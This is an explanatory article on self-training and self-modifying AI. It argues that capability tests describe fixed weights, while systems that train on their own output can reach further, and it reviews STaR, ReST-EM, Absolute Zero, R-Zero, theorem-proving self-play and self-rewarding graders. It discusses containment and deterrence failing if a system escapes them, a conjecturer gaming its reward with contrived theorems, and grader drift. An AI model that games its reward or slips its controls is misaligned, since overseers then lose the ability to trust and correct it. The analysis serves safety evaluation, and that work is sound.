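# Self-training and self-modifying AI: what capability measurements mean when a system can change itself

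## What does a capability measurement assume about the system?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Testers give the system tasks, such as repairing faulty software, breaking into a simulated computer network or answering questions from medical practice, and record how many it completes. AI companies and government institutes use the results to decide whether a system is safe to release and which safeguards it needs. The results describe the system as it was on the day of the test.

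Some AI systems now take part in changing themselves. Self-training means training a model on data it produced, usually after filtering. In self-rewarding methods, the model also produces the scores used to choose what it learns from. Self-modification is broader and covers any lasting change a system makes to its own weights, code, tools or training procedure. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) gathered 1,250 papers on methods of this kind from 2024 to 2026. About three quarters date from 2026, though the search favoured recent work. A system may fail a test, train on its own output and later pass the same test, even though the first result was correct when it was measured.

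### Weights, training and scaffolds

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function. Numbers inside it, called weights, determine how it behaves, and developers set them by training the network in stages. In pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the errors smaller. The result is a base model. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better.

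Later training adjusts the same weights for particular uses. In fine-tuning, developers continue training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a verifier scores the attempts, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The verifier, which decides whether an output is right, can be a proof checker, a test suite, a person or another model. Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed, however many questions the model answers.

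Most systems in practical use consist of more than a model. The scaffold is the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts, and a model that pursues a goal through such software is an agent. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold, which is divided into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The pair excludes the execution state, which holds intermediate plans and short-term working memory, and which the agent typically discards when the task ends. If a model corrects an error halfway through a task, only the execution state changes. If the agent saves the correction to a file for later tasks, the scaffold changes. If somebody trains the model on the correction, the weights change.

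Testers also have to work to find out what a given set of weights can do. This work is called elicitation, and it means drawing out ability a model already has by prompting, tools or light training. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models, and its methods include scaffolds that guide a model through repeated refinement and having several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. AISI warns that without such methods, testers may significantly underestimate what a skilled or malicious user could get out of the same model.

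### What a failed test establishes

"The model cannot do X" is usually shorthand for saying that these weights, with these tools and this much effort, did not do X in testing. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation behind it "is really just a claim about a testing configuration". *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a post on AISI's methods, points out that software bugs can make a task unsolvable, so a failure may have nothing to do with the model. It adds that a pass rate alone doesn't show what further engineering would achieve.

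The configuration includes a limit on how much computation a model may use on a task, and this limit has a large and well-documented effect on measured capability. Testers count computation in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimated time horizon of the best models on its cybersecurity tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's simulated network attack "The Last Ones" would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model that the institute tested could finish it on fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would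 have recorded a failure.

The technical paper behind these figures, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), covers up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Its main experiment tested six models on five benchmarks, with inference budgets ten to a thousand times the usual ones. When a session grew too long, the software replaced its earlier parts with a summary. Each model could submit up to 999 answers per run, and in half of the runs it received feedback after each submission on whether the answer was right. Scores in software engineering, mathematics and general expert knowledge kept rising as budgets grew beyond the usual size. Newer models typically reached higher scores at large budgets, so a fixed budget can understate the capabilities of the newest systems most.

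On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. A plateau is much better evidence of a limit than a single low score, but it is not conclusive. McFadyen and colleagues note that time limits, caps on the number of turns and poor handling of long sessions can each cause a plateau that has little to do with the model.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* partly accepts this, treating a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. A 2025 OpenAI document used almost the same words, and a critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, replied that "the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities". The commentary is right about the purpose, because a safety decision depends on what a system cannot do, which a lower bound does not establish. OpenAI responds by adding a margin, and has treated some models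 as past a danger threshold because it could not rule out that they had crossed it.

All the gains described so far came from unchanged weights.

### Capability within reach

Several ways of keeping a powerful AI system in check depend on measured limits on what it can do. Containment holds the system inside technical boundaries, such as an isolated network, and assumes that it cannot break through them. Deterrence threatens a response, such as a shutdown, and fails if the system can escape or survive it. Trade offers the system something in return for cooperation, which makes sense for the system only while it cannot more easily seize that thing or produce it alone. Companies have openly relied on such limits. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that its "models' own limitations have given us confidence" that they were safe to deploy.

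A little notation makes clear what these arrangements need. Let w₀ be the weights at the time of the test, and let e be the elicitation effort: the prompts, the scaffold, the token budget and the number of attempts. The test yields a score, C(w₀, e). Now let A be the access the system has afterwards, meaning what it may read, write, run or train, and let B be the budget of computing power, time, money and data that it can spend. From w₀, with that access and budget, the system could arrive at various combinations of weights w and set-up e′. Call the set of all such combinations R(w₀, A, B). The reachable capability is the highest score in that set:

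Cmax(w₀, A, B) = the maximum of C(w, e′) over all pairs (w, e′) in R(w₀, A, B)

As long as the tested set-up is itself within reach, the quantities stand in a fixed order:

C(w₀, e) ≤ the best score of w₀ under any reachable set-up ≤ Cmax(w₀, A, B)

Better testing, such as the experiments with larger token budgets, narrows the gap between the measured score and the best score of the original weights. It does much less to narrow the gap between that best score and the reachable capability, because the weights that would score higher do not exist yet. Testers can try a few other sets of weights by fine-tuning a copy of the model, but a short run covers only weights close to w₀.

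Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks on a small budget and 35% on a budget twenty times larger. It then trains for a week on its own successful attempts, and the new weights solve 50%. If the model's access allowed this training, its reachable capability was already at least 50% when it was first tested. The 20% and 35% figures were correct for the original weights, but a containment plan needs to be based on the reachable capability.

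The measured score is sure to match the reachable capability only if A allows no lasting change and the testers found the best set-up possible within B. If A does allow lasting change, the two may still match, since self-training sometimes brings no gain, but someone would have to show that by experiment. People who quote a test score as a forecast therefore usually assume that the system they rely on later has the same weights as the one the testers examined (the fixed-weight assumption).

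Access terms are the clauses in an arrangement that set what a system may read, write, run or train, so they determine A. The budget B affects how quickly the system can improve, and therefore how long anyone can rely on the measurement (its validity period).

OpenAI has begun to describe capability in similar terms. *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, places its Astra model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity because "with the right tools and access" it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Later that month, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Each run produces new weights, and a measurement of the old weights may not apply to them.

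### What a loop can change

Every self-improvement loop has roughly the same parts. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a round in which an updater uses the system's current state and recent experience to generate candidate changes, and an evaluator guides the choice among them. The system then commits the chosen change Δ, which turns state S(t) into state S(t+1) = F(S(t), Δ), and the next round starts from the new state. The equation doesn't guarantee that the new state is better or safer than the old one.

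Loops differ in what they change, and so in what they do to the fixed-weight assumption.

| What changes | Example | How long the change lasts | Are the weights still the tested ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context and memory | A model rereads a draft and corrects it, or saves notes for later | Until the task ends, or as long as the notes remain | Yes |
| Scaffold code | An agent rewrites its own tools or instructions | Until someone reverses it | Yes |
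| Training data | A model writes worked solutions for later training | As long as the files remain | Until the next training run |
| Grader | A model scores its own answers, or revises the scoring rules | As long as the grader stays in use | Until a training run uses its scores |
| Weights | A model trains on its own output | Until someone restores the earlier weights | No |
| Training procedure | An agent designs a new training method for its successor | Across all models trained that way | Until the next training run |

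Changes to the scaffold are typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the weights, as Ren and colleagues observe. Changes to the weights also cost more and alter the model's behaviour broadly. In the notation above, a scaffold edit changes e′ but not w₀, so a sufficiently patient tester could in principle have tried the same scaffold, although there are far too many possible scaffolds to try them all. Changes to training data or to the grader are easy to overlook because they don't affect the weights until the next training run.

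Some systems combine these kinds of change. *SIA* (2026) describes an agent that updates both its scaffold and its weights, whereas several earlier self-editing agents left the weights fixed. Test-time training updates the weights during use to suit the current question or session. A deployed system may therefore no longer have the weights that were tested, even though nobody has started a conventional training run.

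Loops also differ in how much humans still do. Chen and colleagues distinguish three kinds. In the first, a person reviews each change. In the second, an automatic signal selects the changes, while people audit the outcomes and decide on deployment. In the third, called a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies changes with no human review. Nearly all the papers they surveyed study the second kind. They have less information about industry, since outsiders see only what companies publish.

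The degree of human involvement in a loop doesn't determine what the loop changes. A closed loop may only tidy an agent's notes, while a loop with a reviewer at every step may retrain the whole model. Gong and colleagues likewise say that how long changes last, how much a system may alter and how far the loop runs without people need not increase together. For reachable capability, a reviewer counts as part of A. A reviewer who can refuse changes removes some systems from the reachable set, but only those they can recognise as dangerous.

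### One-off and recursive improvement

In recursive self-improvement, each round makes the system better at producing the next round. Much of what researchers call self-improvement is more modest. For example, a model writes several solutions to each of a thousand mathematics problems, a program keeps the solutions that reach the correct answer, and developers fine-tune the model on them once. The model may now solve more problems, but the procedure that improved it has not changed. Repeating the procedure would be recursive only if the better model also produced better training material, making later rounds more productive.

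The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own source code, comes closer. It tests the edited versions on programming benchmarks and keeps an archive of them to build on. Both its task and its self-editing involve writing code, so progress at one can improve the other, but whether it does has to be measured. Gong and colleagues caution that whether a similar coding agent's edits count as recursive depends on how they affect later updates, and a higher benchmark score does not settle that. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets a threshold based on speed. One sign of recursive self-improvement is a generational advance in models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months.

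The idea is much older than language models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and called the first one the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in full in Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*). The argument gives a reason to think that the set of reachable systems could be very large, but it doesn't give a mechanism or a rate, and it assumes that each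 gain in ability is enough to produce the next.

Programs that altered their own methods appeared in the following decades. EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described in the early 1980s, could edit and test its own rules of thumb. Ren and colleagues note that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and pruned unproductive rules by hand.

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a system that rewrites itself without human involvement. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what it can assume about its environment, and a utility function, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher generates candidate rewrites of the machine's code together with attempted proofs. When it proves that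 making a rewrite now yields higher utility than keeping the current code, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher. Because keeping the current code includes the option to keep searching for something better, the proof has to show that the rewrite beats waiting. On this basis, Schmidhuber calls the change globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the available resources.

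A Gödel machine must ignore any rewrite that it cannot prove is an improvement. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, so some useful rewrites may stay out of reach even with unlimited computing power. A real machine must also ignore any rewrite whose proof would take too much time or memory. The Darwin Gödel Machine, named after this design, judges an edit by results on coding benchmarks instead of requiring a proof. Systems that train on their own answers also use other checks in place of such proofs, and how far they can improve depends on how well those checks distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

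## How can a model improve by training on its own answers?

The simplest check is a list of correct final answers. Many collections of mathematics problems include one. A model that reasons in steps also needs examples of the steps, but worked solutions are scarcer because people have to write them by hand. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had the model write these solutions and used the list of answers to decide which to train on.

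### Self-taught reasoning

STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, needs a pretrained model, a large set of questions with answers, and a few worked examples that show the model what format to follow. Each round has five steps:

1. The model reads the worked examples and a new question, then writes out its reasoning and a final answer.
2. A program compares the final answer with the correct one. If they match, it keeps the whole worked answer.
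3. For each question the model got wrong, the program adds the correct answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model tries to write reasoning that leads to it. The program keeps the successful attempts but deletes the hint, as if the model had needed no help.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original pretrained model on everything kept.
5. The fine-tuned model attempts the questions again, which starts the next round.

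Each round of fine-tuning starts again from the original weights. This limits overfitting, in which a model fits its training problems so closely that it does worse on others. It also means that progress carries over to the next round only through the training data. A better model answers more questions correctly, so the next training set covers more of them. The researchers stop when the scores level off.

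The program never checks the reasoning, so a worked answer with a mistake in the middle still goes into the training set if it ends with the right letter. On a multiple-choice question with five options, a blind guess is right a fifth of the time.

The original experiments used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The tests included CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems.

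| What the researchers did with GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Showed it worked examples, with no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Trained it on final answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, the best version almost matched the 73.0% scored by a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger. On GSM8K, the score more than tripled, but the model still failed about nine problems in ten. On addition, the third task, GPT-J initially got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right and almost none of the longer ones. After 16 rounds it reached 89.5% on sums of up to five digits, while a version trained on 10,000 sums without the intermediate steps reached 76.3%.

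The hints raised accuracy by 3.7 points on CommonsenseQA and by 0.6 on GSM8K. The GSM8K gain is doubtful, because the version with hints ran for ten more rounds and the hints supplied solutions to only 0.5% of the training problems. On addition problems, the hints mostly affected the speed and order of learning. With hints, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round, and the model learned several lengths at once. Without them, it generally did badly on sums of a given length until it had mastered sums one digit shorter.

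A question the model always gets wrong contributes nothing to training after filtering, and hints are one way to address this. Without hints, improvement ends once the model stops solving new questions in the training set, and it may never begin. Zelikman and colleagues found that GPT-2, an older and weaker model, could not start improving with this method even on arithmetic.

### The filter as reinforcement learning

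STaR uses ordinary fine-tuning, but the filter makes it a simple form of reinforcement learning. Suppose the model answers a question x by writing reasoning r and then a final answer ŷ, and the correct answer is y. Let the reward be 1 if ŷ = y and 0 otherwise. The expected reward over all the questions is

J = Σ E[1(ŷ = y)]

where 1(ŷ = y) stands for that reward and E for the average over the answers the model might write. A standard method for raising expected reward, the policy gradient, shifts the weights in the direction

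∇J = Σ E[1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(r, ŷ | x)]

The last term, ∇ log p(r, ŷ | x), is the direction in which to move the weights to make this worked answer more likely, and fine-tuning on the answer moves them in that direction. The reward in front of it is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so wrong answers add nothing to the sum, and STaR likewise leaves them out of its training set. The match is only approximate, because STaR uses the model's most likely answer to each question instead of the random samples in the equation, and it takes several training steps on the same batch of answers.

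In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to much larger models, Google's PaLM 2 family, and called their method ReST-EM. They collected 32 varied attempts at each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems, and 64 at each problem in APPS, a set of programming tasks with test cases. They kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that the easy problems would not dominate. They also left out the hints, because in early trials hints led to many more solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning.

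The EM in the name stands for expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between two steps. The first step defines a target distribution of answers:

q(y | x) ∝ r(x, y) · p(y | x)

Here y is a complete solution the model writes to problem x, r(x, y) is its reward, and p(y | x) is the probability that the model writes it. When the reward is 0 or 1, the target is the model's own distribution with every wrong solution removed and the remaining solutions scaled up so that their probabilities sum to 1. The second step adjusts the model's weights to match the target as closely as possible. If the match were exact, then after one round the model would solve, on every attempt, every training problem it had a nonzero chance of solving before.

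A model could improve on its training problems by memorising solutions, so the important measure is its performance on new problems. In the ReST-EM experiments, accuracy on the training problems rose steadily with each round, but test accuracy did not keep pace. The largest model scored 41% on the MATH test after two rounds and 41.9% after three, about six points above where it started. On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round and the second made the model worse, probably because it overfitted to a training set of only 2,342 problems. Repeating the loop still had some value on MATH, since a single round with three times as many solutions per problem reached 40.3%, compared with 41% after two ordinary rounds.

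Singh and colleagues also trained two copies of the model on about 5,000 questions, one with human-written solutions and the other with the model's own, using one solution per question. The copy trained on the model's own solutions did better. They suggest that these solutions are closer to what the model would normally write, and so easier to learn from.

ReST-EM gathers all its attempts from one version of the model before training on them. Most later work on checkable tasks uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the weights change continually and each new batch of attempts comes from the latest version. One common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same problem and makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. Wrong attempts therefore also affect the weights, unless every attempt at the problem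 fails, because the scores are then all equal and the comparison gives no direction in which to change the weights.

### What a one-attempt test misses

Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the success rate. For 64 attempts, the number ReST-EM used on programming tasks, the chance is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%, so the model will probably produce at least one correct solution to train on.

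| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a correct solution in 64 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | 29 |
| 2% | 73% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 6% | about 3,000 |
| 0% | 0% | No number is enough |

If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, a single attempt will fail 98% of the time, and one failure doesn't show whether the success rate is 2% or zero. Averaging over many problems doesn't fix this. Suppose one model solves each of 1,000 problems 2% of the time, while another always solves the same 20 and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, both score about 2%. With 64 attempts per problem, the first will find correct solutions to roughly 730 problems, which gives it a great deal of material for self-training. The second will still solve only the same 20, so it will have almost nothing new to train on.

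Testers can tell the two apart by allowing many attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Self-training tends to turn occasional successes into reliable ones, so pass@k at a large k gives a rough idea of how far the one-attempt score could rise. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that ReST-EM may not close the whole gap between the one-attempt score and pass@k. But pass@k also rose after ReST-EM at every k they tried, so its value for the original weights isn't a ceiling.

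Even after 64 failures in a row, the true success rate could be up to about 4.6% at the usual 95% confidence level. A system with more computing power than its testers can make far more attempts than they did. If the success rate is 0.1%, 64 attempts will usually all fail, but 3,000 will usually include at least one success that the system can train on.

Improving a model by training it on its own answers depends on a verifier that rejects wrong work. On a five-option multiple-choice question, 64 blind guesses will almost certainly include the right letter, so a verifier that checks only the letter will accept worthless reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling GPT-J's answers with more randomness made the results worse for this reason. On addition problems, the model's written working eventually became meaningless.

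A problem the model never solves yields no training data in that round, but it may become solvable later. Almost all of GPT-J's attempts at long sums failed at first, but it gradually learned to solve longer sums by training on shorter ones, even without hints. The researchers had included the short sums in the data set. If the model could write suitable easier problems for itself, it would depend less on people to supply them.

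### Models that write their own problems

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a single model both as a proposer, which writes tasks, and as a solver, which attempts them. Each task has a short computer program, an input and the output the program produces from it. The solver sees part of this and must work out the rest, which may be the output, an input that would produce a given output, or a program that fits several input-output pairs.

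The model writes the tasks in Python, which also serves as the verifier. The system runs each proposed program to obtain the true output, and discards programs that crash, call certain sensitive packages or give different results on two runs. It later runs code to check the solver's answers. Training started from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

The proposer's reward depends on how hard the solver finds the task. If s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the reward is

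- 0 if s = 0 or s = 1
- 1 − s otherwise

With eight attempts, a task that the solver completes once earns 0.875 and a task it completes seven times earns 0.125. Impossible tasks and tasks that it always completes earn nothing. The formula therefore favours the hardest tasks that the solver can sometimes complete, because these leave the most room for improvement while still providing a correct answer to reinforce.

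The main model, a coding model with 7 billion weights, improved from 40.2 to 50.4 on an average of coding and mathematics benchmarks. That was 1.8 points better than the best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected. Its mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on programs. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion weights, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. The starting model also mattered, since Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, gained only 3.2 points. The trained Llama model also occasionally produced reasoning that Zhao and colleagues found worrying enough to call for more safety research.

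The "zero" in the name refers to the tasks used at this stage of training. The model had already been pretrained on large amounts of existing text and code. The researchers also chose the three kinds of task and the verifier.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the outside verifier as well. They made two copies of a model, a challenger that writes mathematics questions and a solver that answers them. The solver answers each question ten times and its most common answer becomes the official one. If p is the share of answers that agree with it, the challenger's reward is

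1 − 2 · |p − ½|

minus a penalty for questions worded too much like others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half the answers agree. The system then generates 8,000 new questions, keeps those on which between three and seven of the ten answers agreed, and trains the solver to give the most common answer. Nothing outside the model confirms that this answer is right.

The average mathematics score of a model with 4 billion weights rose most in the first round, from 42.6 to 48.1. It then reached 48.4 and 49.1 before falling to 46.5 in the fourth round. The *R-Zero* project page reports that practice on questions from an untrained challenger raised the score to 44.4, so part of the gain didn't depend on training the challenger.

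The questions became harder. Judged against GPT-4o's answers, the solver from the first round answered 59% of that round's questions correctly but only 47% of the third round's. The official answers that the solver was trained to give also became less accurate, with 79% correct in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The method was still useful as preparation for other training. When Huang and colleagues followed it with training on human-labelled problems, the model scored 2.35 points higher than with the labelled problems alone, and a model with 8 billion weights gained 3.69 points.

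Work in 2026 examined why these loops stall. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* attributes the stalling to proposers that drift towards trivial or unsolvable tasks. *R-Diverse* (2026) points to hidden repetition. A penalty that compares wording within one batch doesn't stop the challenger from returning to the same topics in later rounds, or from writing questions that look different but need the same reasoning. *Dr. Zero* (2026) starts its proposer and solver from the same base model and trains them on questions that require searching for information, so they can draw on documents as well as on what the model already knows. It uses no human-written questions or answers.

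*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) goes furthest in removing human data, because both models start with random weights. A generator writes programs that produce sequences of bytes when run on a universal Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that can run any program. A learner tries to predict each next byte, and the generator's reward favours sequences at the edge of what the learner can predict. Neither model trains on natural data, yet the learner's prediction loss on such data falls predictably as the two train with more computing power. This early proof of concept shows that some of what a model learns this way carries over to data it has never seen, but predicting bytes somewhat better does not show that the model can solve problems.

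### Two hundred rounds of theorem proving

Chen and colleagues observe that across the literature on self-improvement, models tend to gain more from stronger verifiers, with formal proof checkers the strongest and a model's own judgement the weakest. The most sustained run among these proposer-and-solver systems used a proof checker. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights to write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. They gave it 3,323 theorems to see how many it could eventually prove.

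Their system uses three copies of the model. The solver makes eight attempts at every theorem in each round. For each theorem that remains unproved, a conjecturer writes a simpler, related one, and the solver attempts that too. A third copy, the guide, scores the new theorem on how relevant it is to the original and how cleanly it is stated. The conjecturer's reward is the product of two numbers:

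reward = difficulty score × guide score

The difficulty score is zero if the solver never proves the new theorem, or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. Otherwise it is 1 − s, as in Absolute Zero. The solver trains only on correct proofs of theorems that it proved in at most half of its attempts. This is essentially STaR's filter, but it keeps only hard problems and uses a proof checker instead of an answer list.

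The guide is meant to stop the conjecturer from exploiting the difficulty score. When the researchers removed it, the conjecturer learned to write long, contrived theorems that were hard but taught the solver little. More than 80% of them ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or". When the researchers kept the guide but stopped training the conjecturer, the solver soon learned all it could from the kinds of theorem the conjecturer produced.

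The run lasted 200 rounds and produced 6.3 million attempted proofs. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of theorems each method had proved so far to estimate where it would level off. Their system passed the estimated limit of ordinary reinforcement learning in fewer than 80 rounds, and its estimated limit was 7% higher. Refitting the curve on parts of the data moved the estimates by about 1%, so the difference is probably real, although nobody has run either method to its limit. By the end, the model had proved more of the theorems than a related model with 671 billion weights could prove with four attempts at each theorem.

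That comparison doesn't show that the small model had become the better prover on new theorems. It had about 1,600 attempts at each theorem, trained on its successes along the way, and got credit for every theorem it proved at least once. People and other models also contributed more than the name "self-play" suggests. The researchers chose the theorems, used GPT-5 mini to remove those that were impossible to prove because of errors in translation into Lean, and revised the guide's instructions after reading many of the conjecturer's attempts. They also trained the guide on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini so that it would give its scores in a usable format.

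The system did, however, beat a baseline that drew many attempts from the model without training it, so the model could prove some of the theorems only because training had changed its weights.

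## What happens when the model also grades its answers?

Lean can check a proof, but no program can check whether a letter is tactful or a research report is sound. People can judge such work, but they are slow and expensive, and they may struggle to judge work beyond their own ability. Self-rewarding methods use the model's own judgement instead. R-Zero was already a simple case of this, because it treated a model's most common answer as correct.

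### Grading by rubric

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, started from Llama 2 70B, a base model with 70 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of grading, which they had checked against human rankings. Each round then had five steps:

1. A separate model, which stayed fixed throughout, wrote new prompts in the style of the human-written ones.
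2. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scored each answer out of 5, three times over, and a program averaged the scores.
4. The program paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and dropped the prompt if the scores were equal.
5. The researchers trained the model on the pairs. The new version wrote and scored the answers in the next round.

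The rubric awarded one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Before any training on grading, the fine-tuned model using this rubric ordered pairs of answers as people did 65.1% of the time. With another five-point rubric, which described levels of quality instead of adding up points, it did so only 26.6% of the time.

The training step is direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Let π be the model in training and π₀ a frozen copy from the start of the round. For a prompt x with better answer y₊ and worse answer y₋, define the margin

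m = log [π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)] − log [π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)]

Training then minimises the loss

L = −log σ(βm)

where β is a positive constant and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start π equals π₀, so the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Raising the margin lowers the loss. The formula contains no measure of quality apart from the order of the pair. If the grader puts the worse answer first, training pushes just as hard in the wrong direction.

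| Version of the model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| First, before self-rewarding | 9.9% | 78.7% |
| Second | 15.4% | 80.4% |
| Third | 20.4% | 81.7% |

The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 judges responses to 805 prompts. The model became a slightly better grader even though the later rounds added no new examples of grading. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this happened because the model got better at following instructions in general, and grading is an instruction-following task.

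The average answer also more than doubled in length over the three versions. Language-model judges tend to favour long answers, so some of the rise in win rate may reflect length. The researchers compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written which, and their overall preferences were in the same direction as GPT-4's. Gains in mathematics and reasoning were small, and the score on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7% between the first and third versions. Yuan and colleagues concluded that their method mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had. They expected that the improvement "likely saturates in realistic scenarios", but they stopped after three versions and did not observe where it would level off.

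### When the grader changes

In this method the grader improves only as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by researchers at Meta, Berkeley and New York University, adds direct training for the grader. The model writes seven answers to each prompt and eleven judgements of each answer. For the answer whose scores vary most, it compares the judgements in pairs and picks the one it considers more accurate each time. A program turns these choices into ratings, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results, and the highest- and lowest-rated judgements form a DPO training pair.

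Four rounds of training raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 22.9% to 39.4%. The same procedure without training on judgements reached 35.5%. The training also changed the grader in unintended ways. The model chose the judgement with the higher score in 63% of comparisons in the first round and 98% in the second. When two judgements gave the same score, it chose the one listed first 48% of the time in the first round and 88% in the second.

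A little notation separates a change in the grader from a change in the answers. Let s(g, w) be the average score that a model with weights g gives to answers from a model with weights w. When training turns w₀ into w₁, the self-assigned score changes by

s(w₁, w₁) − s(w₀, w₀) = [s(w₁, w₁) − s(w₁, w₀)] + [s(w₁, w₀) − s(w₀, w₀)]

When a model also grades its answers, the change in its score from one version to the next has two parts. The first is the difference between the new and old answers under the new grader. The second is grader drift, the change in the score given to the same answers. The Meta-Rewarding experiment measured drift by having successive versions grade answers from the original Llama model. The average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 in two rounds, although the model that produced the answers had not changed. The researchers stopped training the grader after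 those two rounds but kept training the model to answer for two more.

A grader can cause problems even if its preferences stay constant. If it always favours long answers, training will produce longer answers. To counter this, the researchers chose the shortest of the high-scoring answers as the better one in each pair, and the longest of the low-scoring answers as the worse one. An outside grader can have the same bias. When they replaced the model's own scores with those of a separate reward model with 34 billion weights, the win rate after one round was 24.6% instead of 27.9%, perhaps because the reward model also favoured long answers.

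### Grading by majority vote

For questions with short final answers, a model can grade its attempts without a rubric. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the same questions it has to answer, without the correct answers. The model makes 64 attempts at a question, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Attempts that match the label get a reward of 1, and the others get 0.

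Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model's attempts are independent. The table gives the chance that the majority is right.

| Number of votes | Model right 60% of the time | Model right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |
| 1,001 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule. If the model is right with probability at least ½ + γ, the chance that m votes produce a wrong majority is at most e^(−2mγ²). If it is right with probability at most ½ − γ, that chance is at least 1 − e^(−2mγ²). Extra votes make the majority more stable, but they do not correct it when it is wrong.

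Training on the majority answer therefore reinforces wrong answers as readily as right ones. For example, a model might be right 60% of the time on some questions in a set and 40% of the time on the rest. This example assumes that training on one question doesn't affect the others, and that training continues until the model always gives the answer it originally favoured.

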